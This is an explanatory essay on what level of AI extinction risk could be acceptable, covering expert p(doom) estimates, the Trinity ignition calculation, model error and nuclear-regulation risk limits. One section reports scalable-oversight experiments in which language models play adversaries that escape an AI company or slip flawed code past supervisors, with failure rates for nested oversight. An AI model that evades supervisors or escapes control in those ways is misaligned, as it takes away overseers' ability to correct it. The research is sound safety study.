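# What level of catastrophic or extinction risk from AI could be acceptable

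## The estimates in public, and why an estimate is not a limit

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause harm on the scale of a whole civilisation. The worst outcome, which researchers call an existential catastrophe, is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could become. Researchers worry mainly that people could cause such a catastrophe by using powerful AI to make weapons or by losing control of the AI itself. Many of the people who build AI have given a p(doom), their personal estimate of how likely it is to cause extinction or something comparably bad. A risk threshold, by contrast, is a limit set in advance on how likely a harm of a given size may be before an activity must stop or change. Aviation and nuclear power work under such limits. Advanced AI has no agreed limit, and people who study the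 risk disagree over whether it could have one, and at what level.

The estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a thread on X. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people) and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Researchers had resigned in this way before, but the response from inside the company was new. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.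 Another colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026).

Within a week the first post had 169 million views. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who wondered how Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job", and *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (Hamiel, 2026) called the claim "absolutely preposterous". Others shared Coxon's concern. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive,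 Dario Amodei, told CBS News, "We need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* noted that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

### The numbers

Hubinger's estimate is typical for the field. Axios gathered estimates from Amodei, Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI. A few weeks later, Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave a much higher estimate in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). The philosopher Toby Ord gave his in the 2020 book *The Precipice*. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the same methods as Hinton, is at the low end. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) summarises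 his view as "effectively zero".

| Speaker | Date | Estimate | Outcome meant | Time span reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | next ten years |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none |
| Elon Musk | cited September 2026 | up to 20% | catastrophe, not further defined | none |
| Geoffrey Hinton | cited September 2026 | 10–20% | human extinction | none |
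| Geoffrey Irving | October 2026 | about 50% | everyone dies | none; actions in the next 2–10 years decide it |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | 1 in 10 | existential catastrophe | next hundred years |
| Yann LeCun | cited 2025 | "effectively zero" | existential catastrophe | none |
| AI researchers (survey) | 2023 | median 5%, mean 16.2% | extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none |
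| AI safety leaders (survey) | February 2026 | median 25%, mean 34% | extinction or permanent disempowerment | before 2100 |

Sam Altman of OpenAI told Axios for *Here's how AI could kill us all* that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", rather than giving a figure.

The two surveys polled very different people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 2023 survey went to 2,778 researchers, of whom 1,321 answered this version of the extinction question. The mean answer was more than three times the median of 5%, because a minority gave very high estimates. The February 2026 figures come from 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk and agreed to share their answers. Nearly all of them had already chosen to devote their careers to this danger, so the 25% figure fairly represents that community but not the profession.

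### Why the figures do not line up

It is tempting to read down the column of estimates and take the middle. But the rows answer different questions.

The estimates differ most visibly in the outcomes they cover. Hubinger means that every human dies. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include outcomes that leave people alive, and so could "permanent disempowerment", a future in which humans survive without control over their affairs. One respondent at the February summit put the chance of extinction alone below 10% but still saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked which outcomes are similarly bad. Anyone who wants to set a limit has to answer that question, because a limit on the chance of a harm is meaningless until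 the harm is defined.

The estimates also cover different time spans, which makes them just as hard to compare. If the yearly probability of the outcome is a constant *h*, the chance of getting through ten years is (1 − *h*)^10. Hubinger's 10% over ten years leaves a 90% chance of getting through, so *h* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. Ord's one in ten covers a century, so the same calculation gives roughly 0.105% a year, a tenth of Hubinger's rate. The summit's median of 25% runs to the end of the century, some 74 years, and comes to about 0.39% a year. The summit's 25% therefore implies a lower yearly risk than Hubinger's 10%, even though it covers a broader outcome.

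Newspapers and newsletters got this timeframe wrong within days. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but then restated it as a chance of destruction "by 2030". An Irish Times column, *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), used the same date in its headline. The error may have come from Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade". A 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 2.4% a year, more than double the rate implied by Hubinger's estimate.

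The yearly rate can mislead, because nobody in this debate thinks the danger is spread evenly. Irving expects what people do over the next two to ten years to determine the outcome. On that view, the risk is concentrated around the arrival of very capable systems, and an average over a century understates the risk in those years. A yearly rate is still useful because safety regulators mostly state their limits per year. At 1.05% a year, Hubinger's estimate is about a hundred times the one-in-10,000 yearly risk to a single person that nuclear regulators treat as too high.

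Estimates also depend on how much restraint each speaker assumes. Someone who expects governments to intervene will give a lower figure than someone who doesn't, even if the two agree on every technical point. When Kestin and Soares polled the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026, they reused the wording of the 2023 survey but told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Before the talk, the median answer among 89 people fell in the 40–60% band, against 5% for the researchers surveyed in 2023. Most of that gap probably comes from who attends a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though Kestin and Soares list the added assumption among the possible causes. The figure under that assumption is arguably more useful for setting a limit. A regulator needs to know how dangerous an activity is if it goes ahead as planned,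 and an estimate that already assumes the regulator will intervene doesn't measure that.

### Size, tolerance and authority

Even if all of this were fixed, and every expert gave a probability for the same outcome over the same years on the same assumptions, the estimates would not set a limit. How large the risk is, how much of it people should tolerate, and who gets to decide are separate questions, and the argument of September 2026 conflated them.

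The size of the risk is a hard question of fact about the future, and experts disagree about it because they picture different things. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and the other sees it as an agent that may come to resist them. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety. Learning the arguments might create worry, or people who are already worried might be more likely to learn them. Still, 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought those risks were overstated.

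How much risk to accept is a value judgement, which a forecast can't settle. Irving estimates the risk at 50% and wants AI development to pause now. Amodei estimates 25% and wants development to slow down, but opposes a pause. Hubinger estimates more than 10% and works at an AI company. It is hard to infer a common limit from these three positions, or even a rule that higher estimates lead to stricter demands. Some people act on the danger without having a limit in mind. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers estimates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation, whether the probability starts at 50% or 1%. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton did state a limit during the Manhattan Project, when he named a chance of igniting the atmosphere above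 which work on the atomic bomb should stop.

People were angriest about who had the authority to decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, given that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares while its chief executive proposed the rules. Coxon had similarly written that the last stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", a line paddo (2026) quotes in *I Agree With Jacob*. This complaint doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone could think the risk is 1%, and tolerable, and still object that a few executives had decided for everyone else.

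### Does a leader who says 25% accept 25%?

A common inference in the September debate was that Amodei must find a 25% chance of disaster acceptable, because he thinks the chance is that high and keeps building AI. This inference rests on the unstated assumption that the risk would vanish if he stopped.

Amodei denies that premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Coxon condemned the reasoning but described it similarly, saying that staff at Anthropic believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. If that is right, the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk one actor adds compared with doing nothing. If, to take invented figures, the total risk is 25% with Anthropic developing AI and would be 27% without it, Anthropic's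 marginal risk is minus two percentage points, and a person who found even a 1% risk intolerable could keep working there with a clear conscience.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that a careful company can lower the overall risk compared with a world in which it did not exist. In this argument, Anthropic adopts a safety practice, recruits who chose Anthropic for that practice tell rival companies so, and the rivals copy it. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but does not attach a probability to that condition.

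The inference fails as it stands, but a weaker conclusion holds. A leader who believes the total risk is 25% and carries on shows that he has no rule of stopping alone when the total reaches 25%. That is far from approving of the risk, but it means the estimate has not worked as a limit on the company whose chief executive gave it.

The marginal argument's central claim is close to untestable, because nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, and the person making the estimate runs a company that gains from the answer. Amodei also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", which means the company adds to the risk through its rivals' models as well as its own. Whether others would build anyway also depends partly on what they believe. Karpf notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slower pace. If they meant it, "they would build it regardless"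 is a weaker excuse among American companies than it was in August, and the argument now depends mostly on China, where it is harder to dismiss.

### Nobody's total

The bigger problem arises when every company reasons this way. Suppose five developers together create a total risk of 25%. Each calculates, correctly, that if it alone withdrew, the other four would fill the gap and the total would drop only to 24%. Each therefore answers for one percentage point. Together they answer for five points, and no company answers for the other 20, although the whole 25% risk would disappear if all five stopped together. A limit that applied only to marginal risk would allow every company to continue and leave the total at 25%.

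Companies use different baselines to measure how much risk a new model adds. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found developers comparing a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, or whatever competitors have already released. If a company treats a risk increase of half a percentage point over its last model as negligible, twenty releases that each add that much will raise the risk by ten points without any of them failing the test. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Comparison with competitors can make it worse, since each firm's release raises the baseline for the next firm's.

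Measuring risk against a baseline can be reasonable. European transport regulation, for example, has a principle that a new system must bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. But mature safety-critical industries mostly judge a system against acceptability criteria set in advance, within a baseline that stays fixed. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are limits defined by what a model can do, with no probability of harm attached. Their safety frameworks also tend to assess one danger at a time, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and Ziosi and colleagues observe that the step of combining these into an overall judgement is often missing or implicit. A company may therefore be unable to state the total risk from its own models, let alone from the industry. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of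 catastrophic accidents for the whole industry, rather than leaving it to individual companies.

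## The Trinity calculation, and the doubt that such numbers can be relied on

Aviation regulators can compare a risk limit with the record of millions of flights. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had no such record when they asked whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If it did, nobody would survive to learn from the result. They had to rely on calculation, and people who want a numeric limit for AI risk often cite that calculation as a precedent.

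### Could the air burn?

The worry came from Edward Teller, at a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley in 1942. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, but great heat can also release energy by making light nuclei fuse. Teller asked whether the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and give off enough heat to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, later the head of theoretical physics at Los Alamos, checked whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding it "just incredibly unlikely" and said that Teller was quickly convinced.

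Nuclei repel each other electrically, so two nitrogen nuclei fuse only if they collide very hard, which takes extremely high temperatures. When they fuse, the energy goes first to fast-moving nuclei, which pass it to electrons in collisions. The electrons radiate it away as they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes without heating the surrounding air. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the electrons lose it. Otherwise the air cools and the burning stops, however violently it began.

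Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller worked out both rates in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report dated August 1946 and usually called LA-602. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that every sufficiently energetic collision led to fusion, that each fusion released as much energy as the most dangerous reaction could supply, and that all of this energy stayed where it was released. Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees.

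They called this narrow margin disquieting, but no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature. The heated region would have needed a radius of about 57 metres, because the fast particles from fusion travel about that far and would carry their energy out of a smaller region. Heating that much air would take bombs with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In a fireball that large, radiation would also gain energy from electrons on its way out, through Compton scattering, which would increase the energy losses.

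The three conceded that some more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself, and that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. Their argument was also complex and had little experimental support, so they thought further work "highly desirable".

Physicists later did much of that work. By 1975 they had measured nitrogen fusion in the laboratory. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) described a new computer calculation at Livermore, the weapons laboratory Batzel directed. The simulated bomb released 375 megatons (the energy of 375 million tons of TNT) in a fraction of a microsecond, into air whose nitrogen fused far more readily than real nitrogen can. The burning added less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy before it stopped. Batzel concluded that ignition was "completely impossible".

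Accounts differ on how much of this anyone knew on 16 July 1945, when the project exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico. LA-602 is dated 13 months after the test, so it can't have been the basis for going ahead, although some popular retellings treat it that way. Bethe told Horgan that the matter was "absolutely clear" beforehand because of Konopinski's calculations at Los Alamos. The project's official history, written in 1947 and quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023), supports his account, recording that the calculations showed losses exceeding gains at any temperature. Konopinski and Teller apparently also wrote a report in 1943, but only references to it have surfaced.

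Teller was a little less emphatic than Bethe. He wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to stress the contrast. Most probably, the theorists worked out the energy balance before Trinity and were convinced by it, but wrote up the full argument, with its factor of 1.6, a year later.

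### Three in a million

LA-602 gives a ratio of energies, not the probability that the world would end. The famous probability comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, for which she had interviewed Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. According to Buck, Compton would not have gone ahead if the chances of vaporising the earth were "more than approximately three in one million", and the calculated figure was "slightly less".

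Later writers misquoted the number as both smaller and larger than it was. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gave odds of "one in three million", which is nine times too small, and Horgan had made the same mistake ten years earlier. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gave three in 100,000, which is ten times too large.

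Compton may never have set such a limit. Buck gives the figure in her own narration, not in a quotation, and Nautilus points out that many of the direct quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Compton's own account, quoted in CSER's *Meet the people out to stop humanity from destroying itself*, contains no number. He told Oppenheimer that the bombs must never be made without "a firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not explode the air or the sea. He also wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run "a chance" of ending mankind, which, taken literally, allows no risk. But AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* notes that Compton lived for three more years without disputing the article, and infers that he probably did accept the limit. His silence about a Sunday supplement article is weak evidence, but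 there is no better evidence for the number.

After the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived Buck's three-in-a-million figure in 1975, Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He was right about the physics, because air either sustains the reaction or doesn't, and the answer would not vary from one bomb to the next. But a probability can also express how sure a person is entitled to be, and in 1945 nobody had measured the reaction that mattered. Compton, according to Bethe, had not even seen the calculations. Three in a million makes sense only as a limit on this kind of doubt, and the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe express the same kind.

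Taken at face value, the limit allowed a serious risk. AI Impacts puts the expected deaths at about 7,000, which is roughly three millionths of the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945. That figure is an average over two possible outcomes, the almost certain one in which nobody would die and the very unlikely one in which everybody would. It leaves out all the people who would have been born later, a loss that Ord thinks may be even greater.

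### When the calculation is itself the risk

Even if Compton did have a limit and a calculated figure just below it, he would still have had to ask how far to trust the calculation. Bethe recalled that in 1942 the physicists also thought an atomic bomb might very easily ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Igniting it turned out to be very difficult. That mistake did no harm, but Los Alamos made a worse one in 1954 with a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They had neglected lithium-7, one of the two natural forms of lithium, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, where it killed one of the crew.

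Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo as an example of model error, the chance that the calculation behind a risk estimate is itself wrong. They argue that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own reasoning holds. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

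The vertical bar means "given", so P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe given that the argument is sound. A safety report provides only this probability. The second term of the sum covers cases where the argument is unsound, and somebody has to estimate it separately.

For Trinity, suppose we assume that the air cannot burn if Bethe's energy-balance argument is sound, so P(X|A) is zero. We also assume a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of ignition if it does. The first term of the sum is then zero, and the second is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. The total is ten in a million, more than three times Compton's limit.

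Ord and colleagues think that the chance of a flaw is higher than 1 in 1,000 for many arguments. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Physicists may well be more careful, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge, but their error rate is probably not many orders of magnitude lower.

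They also distinguish errors in the theory, in the model that applies it and in the calculations. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the theory of his day did not include radioactive heating. At Castle Bravo the theory was sound but the model was too narrow. LA-602's method of exaggerating every known danger protects against a wrong value in the model but not against a process the model leaves out. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged this limit when they wrote that air might burn in some way they had not considered.

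The formula can be abused, though. Anyone can say that a safety argument might be flawed and that disaster might follow if it is, and the product of two invented probabilities will easily be far larger than a tiny estimate of risk. Ord and colleagues consider dropping a pencil, which nobody can prove is harmless. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects a pencil with the end of the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out. Their reply also implies that anyone who gives P(X|not A) a large value needs reasons for it.

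At Trinity the answer depends almost entirely on that value. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the total stays within Compton's limit as long as the chance of ignition given a flaw is no more than 0.3%. A physicist could have made a decent case for a lower figure. Many of the assumptions in LA-602 were pessimistic, so correcting them would have widened the safety margin. Stars provided separate evidence. They have the ingredients, the heat and billions of years in which to burn nitrogen, but as Batzel noted, they show no sign of the abnormally fast reactions that a runaway would need. A second argument helps because both would have to be wrong for the danger to be real.

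Another objection, that doubt about a calculation could just as well lower the risk as raise it, holds for middling estimates, but an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the courts, treating a very low probability as lacking robustness when the number is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen. At higher probabilities, correcting for possible error hardly matters. In an example from Ord and colleagues, it moves an estimate from 10% to 10.001%.

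### The Compton constant

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also campaigns for AI safety, called on AI companies to do their own version of the Trinity calculation. He wanted them to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI, rather than saying "we feel good about it". He told The Guardian that his own calculations put the chance of such a threat to humanity's existence from a highly advanced AI at 90%.

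The article doesn't explain how Tegmark reached 90%. He and three colleagues wrote *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which defines the constant but does not give 90% as its value. The figure probably comes from the results for nested oversight, a scheme in which a trusted AI supervises a somewhat stronger one. If that works, the stronger AI becomes trusted and supervises one that is stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and three steps with an 80% chance each have about a 51% chance of all succeeding. Smaller gaps in strength between the AIs make each step safer but require more steps, and Engels and colleagues calculated the number of steps with the best overall odds.

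To measure the links, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which one side tries to get something past the other. The games involved hiding a secret identity, arguing before a judge, concealing a flaw in computer code and role-playing an escape from an AI company. They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games for every one lost. They then fitted lines to show how skill in each role rises with a model's general ability, and used the lines to predict what would happen when the final AI's general ability was 400 points above the first supervisor's.

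Nested oversight succeeded 9.4% of the time in the escape game, 10.0% in the code game, 13.5% in the identity game and 51.7% in the debate. It therefore failed about 90% of the time in the first two games and nearly as often in the third. The debate result is little better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing at random.

These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. Engels and colleagues instructed the models to play the adversary, measured one link at a time and assumed that the links fail independently. They took the models' general ability from a public ranking that they describe as imperfect. They also assumed a gap of 400 points, and success falls further when the final AI is stronger. The calculation assumes that the AI is trying to escape and that the supervisor is the only defence, and losing control of an AI isn't the same as extinction. The calculation therefore supports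 a conditional claim that the scheme will fail about nine times in ten if a hostile AI is this far ahead of its first supervisor and real oversight works like the harder games. Engels and colleagues say that the method needs more realistic tests before it can estimate the real risk of losing control.

They also raise a problem for anyone setting a limit. Trinity was a single test, whereas companies may have to bring new AI systems under control again and again. These risks compound just as yearly ones do. If there were one attempt a month, each with a 1% risk of losing control permanently, the chance of still having control would fall to half in 69 months, or under six years. A limit like Compton's would therefore have to cover the whole series of attempts, or state how many it allows.

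Even with better games, AI researchers would lack the basis the Los Alamos physicists had for calculating risk. AI Impacts observes that there is no agreed method for calculating extinction risk from AI, no theory of intelligence as solid as nuclear physics, and no data on a system more capable than all humans. The physicists did not know how readily nitrogen fuses, but they could set an upper limit because nuclei cannot fuse more often than they collide. Even at that limit, they calculated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The equivalent worst case for AI is a system that succeeds at whatever it attempts, but starting from that case assumes the disaster, so it cannot set an upper limit on the risk.

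There is also no known law for AI comparable to the energy balance in the Trinity calculation. In the debate game, greater ability helped the judges but not the debaters, which favours oversight. In the code game, greater general ability helped the attackers much more than their supervisors. Nobody knows which game, if either, controlling a superintelligence would resemble.

Such doubts don't justify ignoring the high estimates for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, since doing nothing is also a choice. It also answers the fear that tiny probabilities would prohibit everything, by noting that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Even if Hubinger's 10% were a thousand times too high, the risk would be 1 in 10,000, more than 30 times Compton's limit. Model error is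 a much bigger obstacle for a company that wants to show its risk is below such a limit. The company would have to show that its safety argument is very unlikely to be flawed, or that a flaw would very rarely lead to catastrophe, and it is hard to see what could support either claim without anything like the energy balance.

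## The case for a limit borrowed from nuclear safety

Nuclear regulators also have to limit accidents that are too rare for them to measure how often they happen. They can't use past accidents to set a rule that a power station may kill 100 people no more than once in 100,000 years, and they can't observe a plant for long enough to see whether it complies. Regulators have written such rules for decades, and people who want a limit on AI risk have looked to these rules as a model.

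### How nuclear regulators set limits

In Britain the basic figures come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sorts risks into three regions. HSE regards the highest risks as unacceptable whatever their benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow them. The lowest are broadly acceptable, because they resemble risks that people ignore in daily life. People tolerate the risks in between for their benefits, provided that whoever creates a risk keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

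HSE defines the boundaries by individual risk, the yearly probability that an activity kills a particular person. The upper boundary is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, who have the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". The lower boundary is 1 in a million for both groups. HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite", since most industries do much better. Even in construction, the death rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000.

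ALARP matters most in the middle region, where a company must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, put numbers on this test for chemical plants and other major hazard sites. It valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million, a 2008 figure, and mentioned a suggestion that companies near the upper limit should spend up to ten times the benefit, or about £16.5 million for each death they could expect to prevent.

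The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses HSE's figures for the public. Under ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, accidents at a nuclear site should not give anyone living nearby a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. These figures apply to the whole site, so an operator with several reactors there has to count their combined risk. A 2026 consultation draft of the principles keeps both figures.

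American regulators tied their limit to the risks people already face. Under the safety goals the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in 1986, an average person near a plant should have a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. A second goal sets the same 0.1% limit for cancer deaths, relative to the cancer risk from all other causes. If other accidents kill about 5 in 10,000 people a year, the goal for prompt deaths comes to 1 in 2 million a year.

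Aviation's figure of one in a billion applies to each hour of flight, so it is less strict than it sounds. The Federal Aviation Administration uses it for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, convert it to one such failure in about 114,000 years of flying. Someone who flew nonstop for a year would therefore face a risk only about eleven times lower than HSE's limit for the public.

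None of these figures depends on how many people would die together, so regulators also use societal risk, the yearly probability that a single event kills at least a given number of people. HSE proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion comes from the case of a group of installations on Canvey Island in the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports on them, and after some improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

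ONR is stricter. Its upper level for accidents that kill 100 or more people is 1 in 100,000 a year, and its lower level is 1 in 10 million. The count includes deaths up to a century later, mostly from cancer, but only those in the UK.

Regulators extend such a figure to other death tolls by drawing an F-N line, a limit on a graph of yearly frequency (F) against number of deaths (N). On logarithmic scales, a slope of −1 means that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. HSE's guidance for major hazard sites assumed this slope, which gives the line the formula F = C/N. Under HSE's criterion, C is 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01 deaths a year.

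### Stretching the limits to extinction

Nobody wrote these rules with extinction in mind. HSE warns that its criterion for 50 deaths may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and extinction would kill 160 million times as many people. The calculation is still worth doing because it shows what existing standards would imply if applied consistently.

Extinction kills everyone, so each person's risk of death is at least the probability of extinction. HSE's limit for the public would therefore allow a yearly extinction risk of up to 1 in 10,000, or about 1% over a century. The F-N line would allow only 0.01 divided by 8 billion, or 1.25 in a trillion a year. Both limits start from figures in the same HSE document, but the first is 80 million times higher.

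The two limits differ because the individual limit stays the same however many people share the danger. With 8 billion people exposed, it allows an average of 800,000 deaths a year. The F-N line holds the average at 0.01 deaths a year, or one a century, whether the accident would kill 50 people or everybody. For an accident that kills everyone in a group of 100, the two limits are equally strict. The gap widens as the group grows, but around a factory it is modest, and regulators can apply both.

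Neither limit fits AI well. HSE's 0.01 deaths a year is too strict because it is an allowance for one industrial site, and the world has many. If AI were given the combined allowance of 100,000 sites, the limit on extinction risk would rise to about 1 in 8 million a year. The individual limit is too lenient. Under it, a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing everyone is no worse than the same chance of losing one person, and people not yet born don't count.

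ALARP would still apply below the individual limit, so meeting that limit would not by itself entitle developers to run a risk of 1 in 10,000. Halving that risk would prevent an average of 400,000 deaths a year. HSE values preventing a death at £1.65 million, so this would justify spending £660 billion a year, even before any allowance for gross disproportion.

The slope of the F-N line is also a choice. A slope of −2, which expresses extra aversion to large accidents, would make the extinction limit another 160 million times stricter, though according to HSE's withdrawn guidance, researchers have questioned such adjustments. Countries also disagree about much smaller disasters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of the limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths. The UK limit was 1 in 10,000 a year for the transport of dangerous substances,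 while the Swiss limit was 1 in a billion a year for fixed installations and tunnels. The table extends these limits and the other British ones to 8 billion deaths, with a slope of −1 for the societal limits.

| Existing rule | Yearly limit as written | Yearly limit on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| UK individual risk, upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| UK individual risk, broadly acceptable | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
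| UK transport of dangerous substances, 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 80 billion |
| UK major industrial sites, 50 deaths | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 800 billion |
| UK nuclear sites, 100 deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 8 trillion |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels, 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion | 1 in 8 quadrillion |

The physicist Adrian Kent did a similar exercise for particle colliders in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Some people feared that a collider might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists used astronomical evidence to put upper bounds on the risk, but Kent objected that these bounds were less reassuring than they looked. One team's main bound, 2 in 100 million, still allowed an expected 120 deaths, and another team's most conservative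 bound allowed an expected 60,000.

Kent argued that consistency with established policy on radiation hazards would require a risk no higher than about 1 in a quadrillion a year, even for someone who tolerated a lot of risk and placed no value on future generations. Counting future lives could lower the limit by many more orders of magnitude. The British nuclear rules give a limit on extinction of 1.25 in a quadrillion, close to Kent's figure, if the F-N line starts from ONR's lower level for 100 deaths instead of its upper one.

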